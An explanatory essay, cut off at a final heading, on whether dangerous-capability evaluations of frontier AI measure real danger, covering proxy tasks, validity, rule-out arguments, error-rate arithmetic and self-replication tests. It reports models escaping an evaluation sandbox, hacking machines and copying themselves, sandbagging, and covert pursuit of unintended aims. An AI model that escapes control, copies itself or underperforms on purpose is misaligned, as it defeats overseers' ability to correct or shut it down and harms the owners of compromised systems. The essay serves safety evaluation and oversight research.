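# Do dangerous-capability evaluations measure the danger, or only proxies for it?

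## What are dangerous-capability evaluations meant to detect?

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could do something catastrophic, or help someone do it. Evaluators give the model tasks in areas such as virology, hacking or running its own software, record how it performs, and infer how much harm it would make possible. They mostly test "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some of the evidence often comes from red-teaming, in which people act as adversaries or push a model to its limits to see what it can do.

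Developers need these evaluations because training gives models abilities that nobody asked for, some of them harmful, which developers discover afterwards. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argues for looking for such abilities systematically. Its lead author worked at Google DeepMind, and his twenty co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. The paper covers only extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It lists nine capabilities that could contribute to such harm, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation. By then, ARC's evaluations team, since renamed METR, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release.

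Developers run many of these evaluations themselves, since their staff know the model and have the deepest access to it. They also give access to outside researchers and to auditors who judge independently whether a model is safe to release. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models too. In Shevlane and colleagues' scheme, the results inform decisions about whether to start, delay or pause a training run, whether to release a model and with what restrictions, what to tell regulators and the public, and how heavily to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft.

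### Ability, inclination and help

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can copy itself to another computer will usually tell it to. Success is evidence that the model can do this, but almost no evidence that it is inclined to. A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. Some developers therefore keep a version with fewer safety restrictions purely for testing, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers.

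Shevlane and colleagues leave a model's propensity to cause harm to separate "alignment evaluations". For capability, they propose that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. They deliberately set aside whether anyone would misuse the model or whether it would pursue such goals, so a positive result in a capability test does not predict harm without some estimate of who will try what.

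Evaluators also have to decide whether the threat is a person using the model or the model acting alone. In most biological scenarios it is a person, so evaluators measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than without it. This requires comparing a group that has the model with a group that doesn't. In self-replication the model acts alone, so evaluators let it work without help and see how far it gets. Cyber attacks can take either form, and a result for one does not necessarily hold for the other, because a model that cannot finish an intrusion by itself may still save a skilled hacker weeks of work.

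### Self-replication, from the fear to the decision

The feared outcome in this case is an AI system that runs on machines its developer does not control, pays for its own upkeep and copies itself, so that nobody can switch it off. In *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) use "loss of control" for the wider class of scenarios in which AI systems operate outside human control, with no clear way to regain it.

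To test for a dangerous capability, evaluators first need a threat model, an account of who or what causes the harm, by which steps and with which resources. For example, a model inside a company might steal its own weights and escape, or a criminal might download an openly published model and run it, with no need for theft. Evaluators who consider only the first case will concentrate on escape and may learn little about the second. Shevlane and colleagues list unknown threat models among the basic limits of these evaluations, since a very capable model could find routes to harm that nobody has written down.

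The threat model determines the target property, the real-world ability evaluators want to detect. For self-proliferation, Shevlane and colleagues describe a model that can break out of its environment by exploiting a software flaw or winning over an engineer. It can also exploit gaps in monitoring, earn money through crowdwork or ransomware, spend that money on cloud computing, operate many other AI systems, and find ways to get its own code and weights out. They say the capability "could include" these abilities, but leave open whether a model needs all of them and how reliably. Both matter, because a model with an 80% chance of success at each of five independent steps would complete all five only about a third of the time. Running many copies in parallel would raise the chance that at least one succeeds, at least until a failed attempt alerted someone.

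Evaluators cannot let a model act freely to see what happens, so they use a proxy task, a safer or cheaper task whose result stands in for the target property. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, gives the ability to copy model weights onto a new server as its example of a capability that would help an AI system evade human oversight. Copying weights is a component task, which covers one step of a longer activity. In an end-to-end test, the model must carry out the whole activity, usually in a simplified environment. If the evaluators supply the second server, the passwords and the instruction, and nobody tries to stop the copying, the test does not measure whether the model could escape, obtain money or overcome resistance.

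The task produces a score, such as six successes in ten attempts. Some evaluators convert such results into a time horizon, the length of the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The score depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts. It also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during the test. A model can score zero because it lacks the ability, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that it may also have refused the task or deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging.

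People also drop the test conditions when they repeat scores. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, describes tests of whether agents can autonomously acquire resources and replicate, then states that later work "confirmed that 11 of 32 evaluated systems already possess this capability". This wording presents a result obtained under particular conditions as a property of the models. The section on replication tests describes what those systems did and in what environment.

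Next the developer compares the score with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or stop. Self-replication may have no such threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) placed autonomous replication among the subjects for which the company was still developing threat models and evaluations. Replication was not in a category with thresholds, so a high score on a replication test triggered no specified response under that version. Where a threshold exists, it usually describes an effect in the world, and somebody must decide which score corresponds to it. The Frontier Model Forum considers this one of the hardest parts of the work.

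When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer still has to decide what to do with it. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI rated a model for security work at "Critical", the top level of its cyber scale, and released it the same day to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The release is defensible if vetting keeps the model away from attackers, but no one could have predicted it from the rating alone.

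### Why evaluators cannot simply look

Dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to detect what would happen if a particular actor, with particular resources, used the model to cause harm while others tried to prevent it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno, an intern at the Washington think tank, describes this using a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. The actor climbs towards it on a ladder whose rungs are resources such as expertise, money, materials, staff and access. States, criminal groups and trained biologists already have some of these rungs, and AI may add more by supplying information, writing code or troubleshooting failed steps.

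On this account, a model has no single level of danger. An ordinary person given advice on enriching uranium still lacks centrifuges and fissile material, but a state with a civilian nuclear industry might find the same advice useful. Musheno therefore wants evaluators to name the harm and the actor, identify the bottleneck that the model weakens, and measure the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. Evaluators would also report which human interventions and physical constraints remain. This account provides no units of measurement, and one resource cannot always replace another, as good advice cannot replace fissile material. But it does show why a score is hard to interpret when no actor is specified.

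Evaluators can rarely test the harmful act itself. To test directly whether a novice could make a pathogen with a model's help, researchers would have to let the novice make it. Trying an attack on a hospital's network without permission is a crime whatever the motive. A real test of self-replication could itself cause a disaster, and Shevlane and colleagues caution that a badly managed test might lead to actual proliferation. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Musheno concludes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real conditions and that, after such failures, they should not do so.

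Safe substitutes can overstate or understate the danger, so evaluators cannot correct for them by assuming that they always err in the same direction. A test without defenders makes an attack look easier than it is. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a laboratory trial also removes obstacles that a malicious group would face, because it gives participants a clear goal, a bench and the materials. But a test can understate the danger if attackers have months where the evaluators had days, or have better tools that appear after the test.

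### Four kinds of validity

Test designers describe these gaps with terms borrowed largely from psychology and education. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. A multiple-choice virology test lacks it if evaluators report the scores as laboratory skill when the questions only required recall. Content validity is the degree to which a test covers all parts of the property. A self-replication suite that tests copying files and renting servers but not earning money leaves out part of the property, however well it measures the rest.

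External validity is whether a result holds outside the test conditions. A model that breaks into an undefended practice network, for example, may not be able to break into a bank's network with security staff on duty. Predictive validity is whether scores forecast later real-world outcomes. Evaluators could check it by recording models' scores on practice intrusions and seeing whether the higher-scoring models later accomplish more in real attacks. Such data are hard to get for catastrophes because people try to prevent them. Song and colleagues judge that current benchmarks and audits often have weak external and construct validity, and that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

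### What the frameworks do with the results

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to write evaluations into their internal policies, and developers soon did. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of what people now call frontier safety frameworks, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have followed. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks. The frameworks of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI differ in detail, but according to the Frontier Model Forum the tests play a similar role in each. Staff look for capabilities that the company named in advance, and their findings inform decisions about safeguards and further development.

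The Forum describes a series of increasingly demanding evaluations, though practice is often messier. Developers first compare the new model with older ones, and can stop if it is clearly weaker than a model they have already judged safe. Otherwise they may test for a bottleneck, a skill that experts think an actor must have to cause the harm, such as the laboratory technique that novices lack. If the model fails, developers can make a rule-out argument, which holds that the model is safe because it failed tasks that any dangerous model could do. The most demanding option simulates a long stretch of the threat, for instance by having novices attempt a harmless version of the core laboratory steps with and without the model. Developers also watch for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous one and so use as a warning.

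The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its thresholds by effects in the world. One concerns AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. Another, on automated research, counts as met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's own contribution plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. No test measures these effects directly. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed, and instead asks for a strong overall argument for safety. It had already met this difficulty in February, when Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research-automation threshold then in force, but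 said that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still works more like a trigger. A model at "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at "Critical" could open unprecedented new ones; either finding calls for safeguards. These findings also depend on judgement. In August 2026 OpenAI combined test results with expert assessments and concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. It designated the model Critical on 1 September, after further evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes this level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

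Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had by then begun to rewrite the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes evaluations of models and safeguards, with a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it goes to the public. This is still the developer's own process. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law under which government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that regulators could then block a release, or even training, if they found the risk unacceptable.

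## What follows when a model fails or passes a proxy task?

A rule-out argument works only if the proxy task is necessary for the danger, so that any model able to cause the harm could also do the task. A developer who restricts a model because it passed, meaning that it completed the task, assumes instead that most models able to do the task could also cause the harm, which requires the proxy to be close to sufficient. For example, someone who cannot swim one length of a pool cannot swim the English Channel, but swimming a length is weak evidence that a person could cross the Channel, because most people who can swim that far could not.

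Evaluators design most proxy tasks to rule out danger, but people often conclude from a pass that a model is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, draw both conclusions from the same kind of task. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. One type, the inability argument, holds that an AI system is too weak to cause a catastrophe even with every restriction removed. A red team lists strategies for causing the catastrophe, then designs tasks that a system must be able to do to carry out those strategies. Developers train the system on demonstrations of these tasks, and if it still fails, they conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability.

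This argument requires only that the proxy task be necessary for the dangerous capability. But Clymer and colleagues add that developers can "easily provide evidence" of a dangerous capability by showing that a system performs an array of proxy tasks. The strength of that evidence depends on how many harmless systems could also perform them, which the design procedure doesn't address. One of their sample tasks is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. It is a proxy for surviving and self-copying online until the system has built up substantial funds. Setting up an account is far from sufficient for that, since the system would still have to earn money, pay for computers and avoid being shut down. It isn't necessary either, because the system could earn or steal money elsewhere. The task is offered only as an illustration, but it shows that a plausible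 proxy can be neither necessary nor sufficient.

Evaluators can be more confident that any dangerous model would pass a proxy task if they choose an easier one. A model that cannot exploit a textbook software flaw is unlikely to break into a defended network, even with better prompts and tools that somebody may find later. Clymer and colleagues call the gap in difficulty between the two tasks a margin of safety. But improving models soon pass the easy tasks, and a pass is little evidence of danger because many harmless models pass too. Evaluators then need harder tasks, for which it is more difficult to argue that every dangerous model would succeed. Clymer and colleagues therefore rate the inability argument as potentially strong for weak systems but expect it to scale poorly. They think a system able to automate half of cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities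 on their list.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, apply the inability argument to hacking. They describe proxy tasks as tasks on which performance correlates with the real ability. They set a higher standard for developers who want to argue from failure, which is that failing the tasks must imply that the threat is of no concern. Correlation alone does not guarantee this, because even a high correlation can have exceptions, and the model being evaluated may be one. They also want evaluators to measure how unaided people at different skill levels score on the same tasks. Without such baselines, nobody knows which score would mean that a model gives a beginner the abilities of a trained attacker. They warn, too, that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks at which the model happens to do badly.

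### The assumptions behind a failed test

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, ask what has to be true before a developer can treat failure on the proxies as a reason to release a model. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. They find three main assumptions behind tests of existing models:

- **Complete threat modelling.** Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, including any that the model could find and they could not.
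- **Valid proxies.** A model that fails the proxy task cannot succeed at the more complex dangerous one.
- **Adequate elicitation.** Evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability, so a recorded failure is not the result of a poor prompt or a missing tool.

Each assumption can fail while the others hold. If the threat modelling is incomplete, evaluators have no test for the route that someone eventually takes. If the proxy is invalid, they test a known route, but a model can complete that route without the tested skill. If elicitation is poor, they record the wrong result on the right task. Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for predictions about future models, including that warning signs will appear early enough to act on.

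They think all three are easier to justify when the threat is a person misusing the model, because evaluators then have a human standard to meet. Evaluators need to find only the routes that malicious people would find, and elicit only what those people could elicit. Experts in hacking or biology may know the routes as well as the attackers do. Developers can also give evaluators an advantage by providing a version of the model without safety training and letting them train it further, while the public has only monitored access.

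Evaluators have no such standard when an AI system acts on its own. The system might notice a route to the harm that no person has thought of, or cause the harm in an inhuman way that doesn't require the skill tested by the proxy task. Evaluators would have to elicit close to its full ability, even though it might be deliberately underperforming. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify the assumptions in this case.

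Their claim about misuse is modest. A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), calls it "extremely likely" that current evaluations miss important routes or fail to draw out abilities. The evaluators' advantage also disappears if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, since attackers can then train the model as they like. A state may also have specialists and data that no evaluator can match. So for misuse, the assumptions are justifiable only against particular attackers and only while the weights stay secure.

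Barnett and Thiergart therefore propose regulation. A developer whose case for safety relies on evaluations would have to list and justify its assumptions, and outside experts would review the justifications. The developer would publish the assumptions and justifications unless doing so was unsafe, for example because it would alert attackers to a new route. Development would stop if evaluations showed a sufficiently high probability of danger, if the list was missing, or if the justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability.

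The last condition is demanding because, if nobody can yet justify the assumptions for autonomous AI, the rule would halt work on any high-risk system whose developer's only evidence against that risk was that the model had failed the evaluations. Many people who reject such a halt could still accept the duty to disclose. A regulator willing to tolerate some doubt would also want to know which assumption a company was least sure of.

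### Routes that bypass the proxy

A proxy skill is not necessary for a harm if there is even one way for the harm to happen without it. If a developer has published a model's weights, for example, the model could run outside the developer's control even if a perfect test showed that it could not steal them.

The same objection arose over Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company claimed that a model would need two abilities to do this: a basic awareness of its own situation, and an ability to act unnoticed that matched the most skilled humans. Proxy tasks indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of them, which is enough for safety if both really are necessary.

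Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, looked for cases of severe harm that required no such concealment. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone with privileged access made one bad change, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

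The Knight Capital case is weaker evidence than the CrowdStrike failure because its loss falls below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which is more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both cases were also accidents, and a model trying to carry out a long plan might still need to conceal it. But DeepMind's argument relied on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the CrowdStrike failure is a counter-example. A model with similar access could do similar damage with one change, before anyone had a reason to look for it.

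Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also judged the test results separately from the claim that these abilities are necessary for severe harm. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show the abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in actual use. DeepMind could therefore improve its tests considerably and still have a weak argument, unless it also gave better reasons for the claim of necessity.

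Goemans and colleagues partly address the problem of missing routes by proposing that evaluators start with the easiest ways of causing serious harm, such as helping someone with no security background to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. If a model cannot help with these, it probably cannot help with anything harder. Evaluators would then not have to test every route, provided that what is easy for people is also easy for models. Barnett and Thiergart cast doubt on that assumption by suggesting that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that people miss, regardless of how well it does on simpler tasks.

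Goemans and colleagues accept that nobody can list new kinds of cyber attack in advance. They would rely on monitoring after release to deal with these, with a plan to withdraw the model if necessary. They concede that harm could come faster than the response, and that a developer cannot recall a model whose weights it has published.

The claim that a dangerous model must be able to pass a proxy task is easiest to defend when the task tests something that every route to the harm requires. A model running outside its developer's control needs a computer, for example, but it doesn't need to rent one through a cloud company's website. A model that fails a task based on how people usually do something may therefore still be able to do it another way.

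### How far a fail lowers the probability of danger

In their companion paper, Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a pass sets a lower bound on a model's ability but a fail sets no upper bound. A model that fails may succeed later with better tools. On one set of hacking tasks, a new harness raised the same model's success rate from 5% to 71%. Barnett and Thiergart are right about the bound, but a fail still lowers the probability of danger whenever dangerous models are more likely to pass than harmless ones. If the proxy ability is strictly necessary for the danger and elicitation is perfect, every dangerous model passes, so a fail brings the probability to zero. Goemans and colleagues similarly propose giving the claims in a safety case probabilities instead of treating them as simply true or false.

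How likely a model is to be dangerous after it passes or fails a proxy task depends on the test's error rates. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a 10% probability before testing. If the test catches 90% of the dangerous models, 90 of them pass and 10 fail. If 20% of the 900 harmless models also pass, that adds 180 passes and 720 fails. Of the 270 models that pass, 90 are dangerous, or 33%. Of the 730 that fail, 10 are dangerous, or 1.4%.

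The table shows the same calculation with other invented figures. If the test detects only half of the dangerous models, a model that fails it still has a 6.5% probability of being dangerous, more than four times the probability in the earlier calculation.

| Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Danger after a fail | Danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0% | 36% |
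| 90% | 20% | 1.4% | 33% |
| 50% | 20% | 6.5% | 22% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 2% | 1.1% | 83% |

In the top row, the proxy is perfectly necessary, so every dangerous model passes, but nearly two-thirds of the models that pass are harmless. A pass is convincing evidence of danger only if few harmless models can do the task, as in the bottom row. If dangerous and harmless models pass equally often, neither a pass nor a fail changes the probability that a model is dangerous.

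Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the general formula. Kaur works at the research arm of a security company, but the mathematics is standard. If q₁ is the chance that a dangerous model passes one test and q₀ the chance that a harmless one does, then after n independent tests, all failed:

odds of danger afterwards = odds before × [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

In the 90% case, the odds before testing are 1 to 9. One fail multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, or one-eighth, which lowers them to 1 to 72. In the 50% case, one fail multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.8, or five-eighths, so it lowers them less.

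Whether 1 to 72 is low enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Under Kaur's rule, a regulator who considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as a needless delay should allow release only when the odds of danger are 1 to 100 or lower. A fail on the better of the two tests would narrowly miss that standard. So a critic can agree that a fail is evidence and still oppose release if the possible harm is catastrophic and the developer has only one failed test.

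To use the formula, evaluators need to know how often the test detects dangerous models. Kaur recommends measuring this rate on a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability being tested. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate. The measured rate will be too high for the target model if the target recognises a test and holds back while the control does not.

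Evaluators also can't build a control for a route they haven't foreseen. Suppose, in the same invented example, that the test catches 90% of the models that are dangerous by the known route, but that half of the dangerous models would use some other route and pass no more often than harmless ones. The test then catches only 55% of all dangerous models, and a model that fails still has a 5.9% probability of being dangerous. The control would still show a 90% catch rate, from which the evaluators would calculate a probability of 1.4%.

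### Several steps and several attempts

Evaluators who test a long activity through component tasks have to combine the results, and the combined estimate depends on whether the model can recover from a mistake. In a second invented example, the activity has four steps and the model succeeds at each 80% of the time. If it gets one attempt at each step, and the steps don't affect one another, its chance of completing the activity is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the same model gets two independent attempts at each step, its chance at each rises to 96% (1 − 0.2²), and its chance of completing the activity rises to 0.96⁴, or 85%.

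Repeated attempts at the same step are often not independent. A model that fails because it lacks a password or has misunderstood a program will probably fail again for the same reason, so a second attempt adds little to its chance of success. A defender who noticed the first attempt may also have fixed the weakness the model was trying to use.

The outcomes of the steps can also share a cause. Suppose success at all four depends on whether the model has understood its tools, which it does in 80% of runs. The four steps then succeed or fail together, and the model completes the whole task in 80% of runs, even without a second attempt. An evaluator who multiplied the four scores would report 41%, about half the true rate. Similarly, if one faulty harness made a model fail ten different proxy tasks, the ten failures would be hardly more evidence than one.

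A model's chance of finishing a task also depends heavily on how much progress it loses when it fails. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests that divide a task into milestones and start the model from a prepared state at each one. Suppose there are k milestones and the model has the same small chance p of success at each. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, its chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly Bpᵏ. If it keeps its progress, the chance is roughly (Bp)ᵏ/k!, which is much larger when B is large, because the model no longer needs k successes in a row.

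Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this reasoning to a published test in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unaided attempts at each of four milestones. If each failure erases all progress, these results show with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the whole task within 169 attempts is below 1%. A more exact calculation raises the number to 185. If the model keeps its progress, the results support the same claim for only 10 attempts, where one attempt means one try at one milestone. All these figures assume that the prepared states are no harder than those the model would reach by itself, that no hidden cause links the attempts and that there is no other route to the goal. The researchers stress that the test checks none of these assumptions.

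Repeated attempts also change what it means to pass. A model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An evaluator who reports the best of ten will therefore usually record the task as solved, while one who reports the average will record a 20% success rate. Both results are correct, but they are relevant to different attackers. The 89% figure applies to an attacker who can retry in private and recognise a success, such as someone developing an exploit on their own computer. The 20% figure is closer for an attacker who gets one chance against an alert defender.

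Best-of-ten scoring also makes harmless models more likely to pass. Suppose that the 20% and 90% in the first example are the chances that a harmless model and a dangerous one pass on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. Then 89% of harmless models and practically all dangerous ones would pass at least once in ten attempts. A pass would raise the probability of danger only from 10% to 11%, while ten failures would almost rule it out. Generous scoring therefore suits an argument that a model is not dangerous, but a developer who wants to claim that a model is dangerous needs a task that harmless models keep failing however often they try.

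Ten failures are less conclusive when the ability is unreliable. A model with a 20% success rate will fail all ten attempts about one time in nine, and at 95% confidence ten failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. Evaluators who publish only "solved" or "not solved" hide this uncertainty. They need to report how many attempts they made, how many succeeded, and what they counted as one attempt. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from an expert as one attempt if each prompt is adapted to the model's last reply, because the prompts are not independent.

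Published results often leave such details out. Anthropic reported in its Claude 2 model card that four of 328 test prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But it sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. As Kaur points out, readers therefore cannot calculate how often a single response would be harmful, which is the rate that matters to someone using the model.

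## Have tests of self-replication measured self-replication?

Each published test has measured part of self-replication. Some evaluators tested the steps one at a time. Others let a model carry out a whole cycle of copying, but on machines they had prepared and with little or no resistance. None covers everything in Shevlane and colleagues' description of self-proliferation, in which a model escapes its developer's control, pays for its own computing and gets round monitoring. But models have become much better at the parts researchers test. Experiments in 2026 also weakened the assumption that a runaway model would need data-centre hardware, which had been one reason to think the problem was distant.

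### The first tests

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC's evaluators tested whether an early version could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They found it ineffective at this, but the finding was preliminary because they had not trained the model for the task and did not have the final version.

The same group then built 12 tasks, described in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment and colleagues, 2024). Four simple agents, built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, completed only the easiest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues warned that these failures gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

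At Google DeepMind, Phuong and colleagues (2024) included self-proliferation among the abilities they tested in Gemini models. They divided tasks into milestones and measured how much help a model needed from a human expert to complete them. Unlike a pass-or-fail score, this measure can distinguish a model that lacks one fact from a model that needs help at every step. But it depends on the solution the expert has in mind, and a model that needs a lot of help with that solution might need little with another.

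Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made a much stronger claim in the title of their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested one model from Meta and one from Alibaba. In ten trials, Meta's model made a separate, working copy of itself 50% of the time, and Alibaba's did so 90% of the time. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* describes two scenarios. In one, the researchers set the model up to notice an approaching shutdown and copy itself first. In the other, they told it to make a copy and have the copy do the same. The models dealt with missing files and software conflicts on their own, sometimes by restarting the computer.

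This took some skill, but the researchers had removed most of the obstacles. They supplied the graphics processors and a harness for operating the computer, and the models already had access to their own weights. The models did not have to break in anywhere, pay for anything or hide. They were also following instructions, as BGR points out.

The group later tested 32 systems and reported that 11 could replicate, a result that *ANCHOR* repeats without stating the conditions. The claim holds if self-replication only requires a system to start a second working instance of itself on a prepared machine. A short script can do that too, but the models worked out the steps themselves, which makes the result interesting. The researchers owned the machines and could have switched them off at any time, however, so their experiments are only weak evidence about a system beyond anyone's control.

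### Testing the steps separately

The UK's AI Security Institute tests the steps of self-replication separately, with a benchmark called RepliBench. Its designers, Black, Stickland and colleagues, divided autonomous replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out, copying the model onto new computers, and staying on those computers for long periods. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups. They first tested five frontier models, which succeeded at many of the components, but they concluded that none was a credible threat at the time.

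Later models did much better. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 groups, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The benchmark's tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

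An average above 60% is hard to convert into a chance of replicating. A model could average 64% by always completing seven of the 11 groups and never completing the other four. If replication required a step from those four, the model would never replicate. The institute's results were somewhat uneven in this way, as the best models were good at simplified versions of the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new computers and keep access to them.

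The UK AI Security Institute judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions, because they would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing, and the benchmark's tasks are easier than the real actions. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to.

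The institute defines self-replication as models making new copies of themselves without an explicit prompt to do so. RepliBench does not test whether models are inclined to do this, and the institute reported no evidence so far of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

### Tests of the whole sequence

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, published a test that combined the steps. An agent had to break into another computer, install the software it needed, copy a model's weights there and start a working copy, which could then attack another machine. The researchers called it the first documented case of AI self-replication through hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. They had given the target computers weak defences and told the agents which machines to attack, but the agents had to find the weaknesses themselves.

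The headline result was that the success rate rose within a year from 6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that OpenAI's models also improved, and Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* gives a rate of 33% for GPT-5.4.

But Claude and GPT cannot access their own weights, which their developers keep on company servers, so Palisade had them install Qwen, an openly published model from Alibaba. The 81% is therefore the rate at which Opus 4.6 broke into a computer and set up a different model. Only the Qwen agents copied themselves, and they succeeded less often. Palisade reports success rates of 6% to 19% for a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters (a rough measure of its size), and 33% for a newer one with 27 billion, running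 on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor.

These lower figures are the better measure of self-replication in the strict sense. They also matter for whether a chain of copies would continue. Opus can make the first jump, but it leaves behind a copy of Qwen, so the next jump depends on what Qwen can do. In one run, the 27-billion-parameter model completed such a chain from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country. It averaged about 50 minutes per successful jump.

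Palisade also built a simulator to estimate how far agents would spread if they succeeded as often in the real world as in the test. In the simulation, with an unlimited supply of targets, Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade presents this as an upper limit. A real agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough processors by itself, and good defences would stop most attempts immediately. Making copies as capable as Opus would also require Opus's weights, and the test did not measure whether the model could obtain them.

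A group led from the University of Toronto tested a similar design on a more varied network that included Windows and Linux computers and small internet-connected devices. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues describe it as a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Ordinary worms exploit weaknesses their programmers chose in advance, so defenders can stop them by repairing those weaknesses. This one worked out a separate approach for each target. It also ran openly published models on the machines it had taken over, so it could continue on stolen computing power.

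Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports an agent's success rates on three steps of self-replication. The agent found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time and copied itself 88% of the time, for a combined rate of about 37%. The researchers had supplied ready-made tools for the copying, so the 88% partly measures the quality of those tools.

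These figures seem to contradict the UK institute's finding that models were worst at the late stages. Newer models probably explain some of the difference. But the Toronto researchers' tools also made a late step easier, while the agent still had to do the hard work of finding and exploiting weaknesses. To learn which step is holding models back, evaluators have to account for the help they gave with each one.

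### Replication on cheap devices

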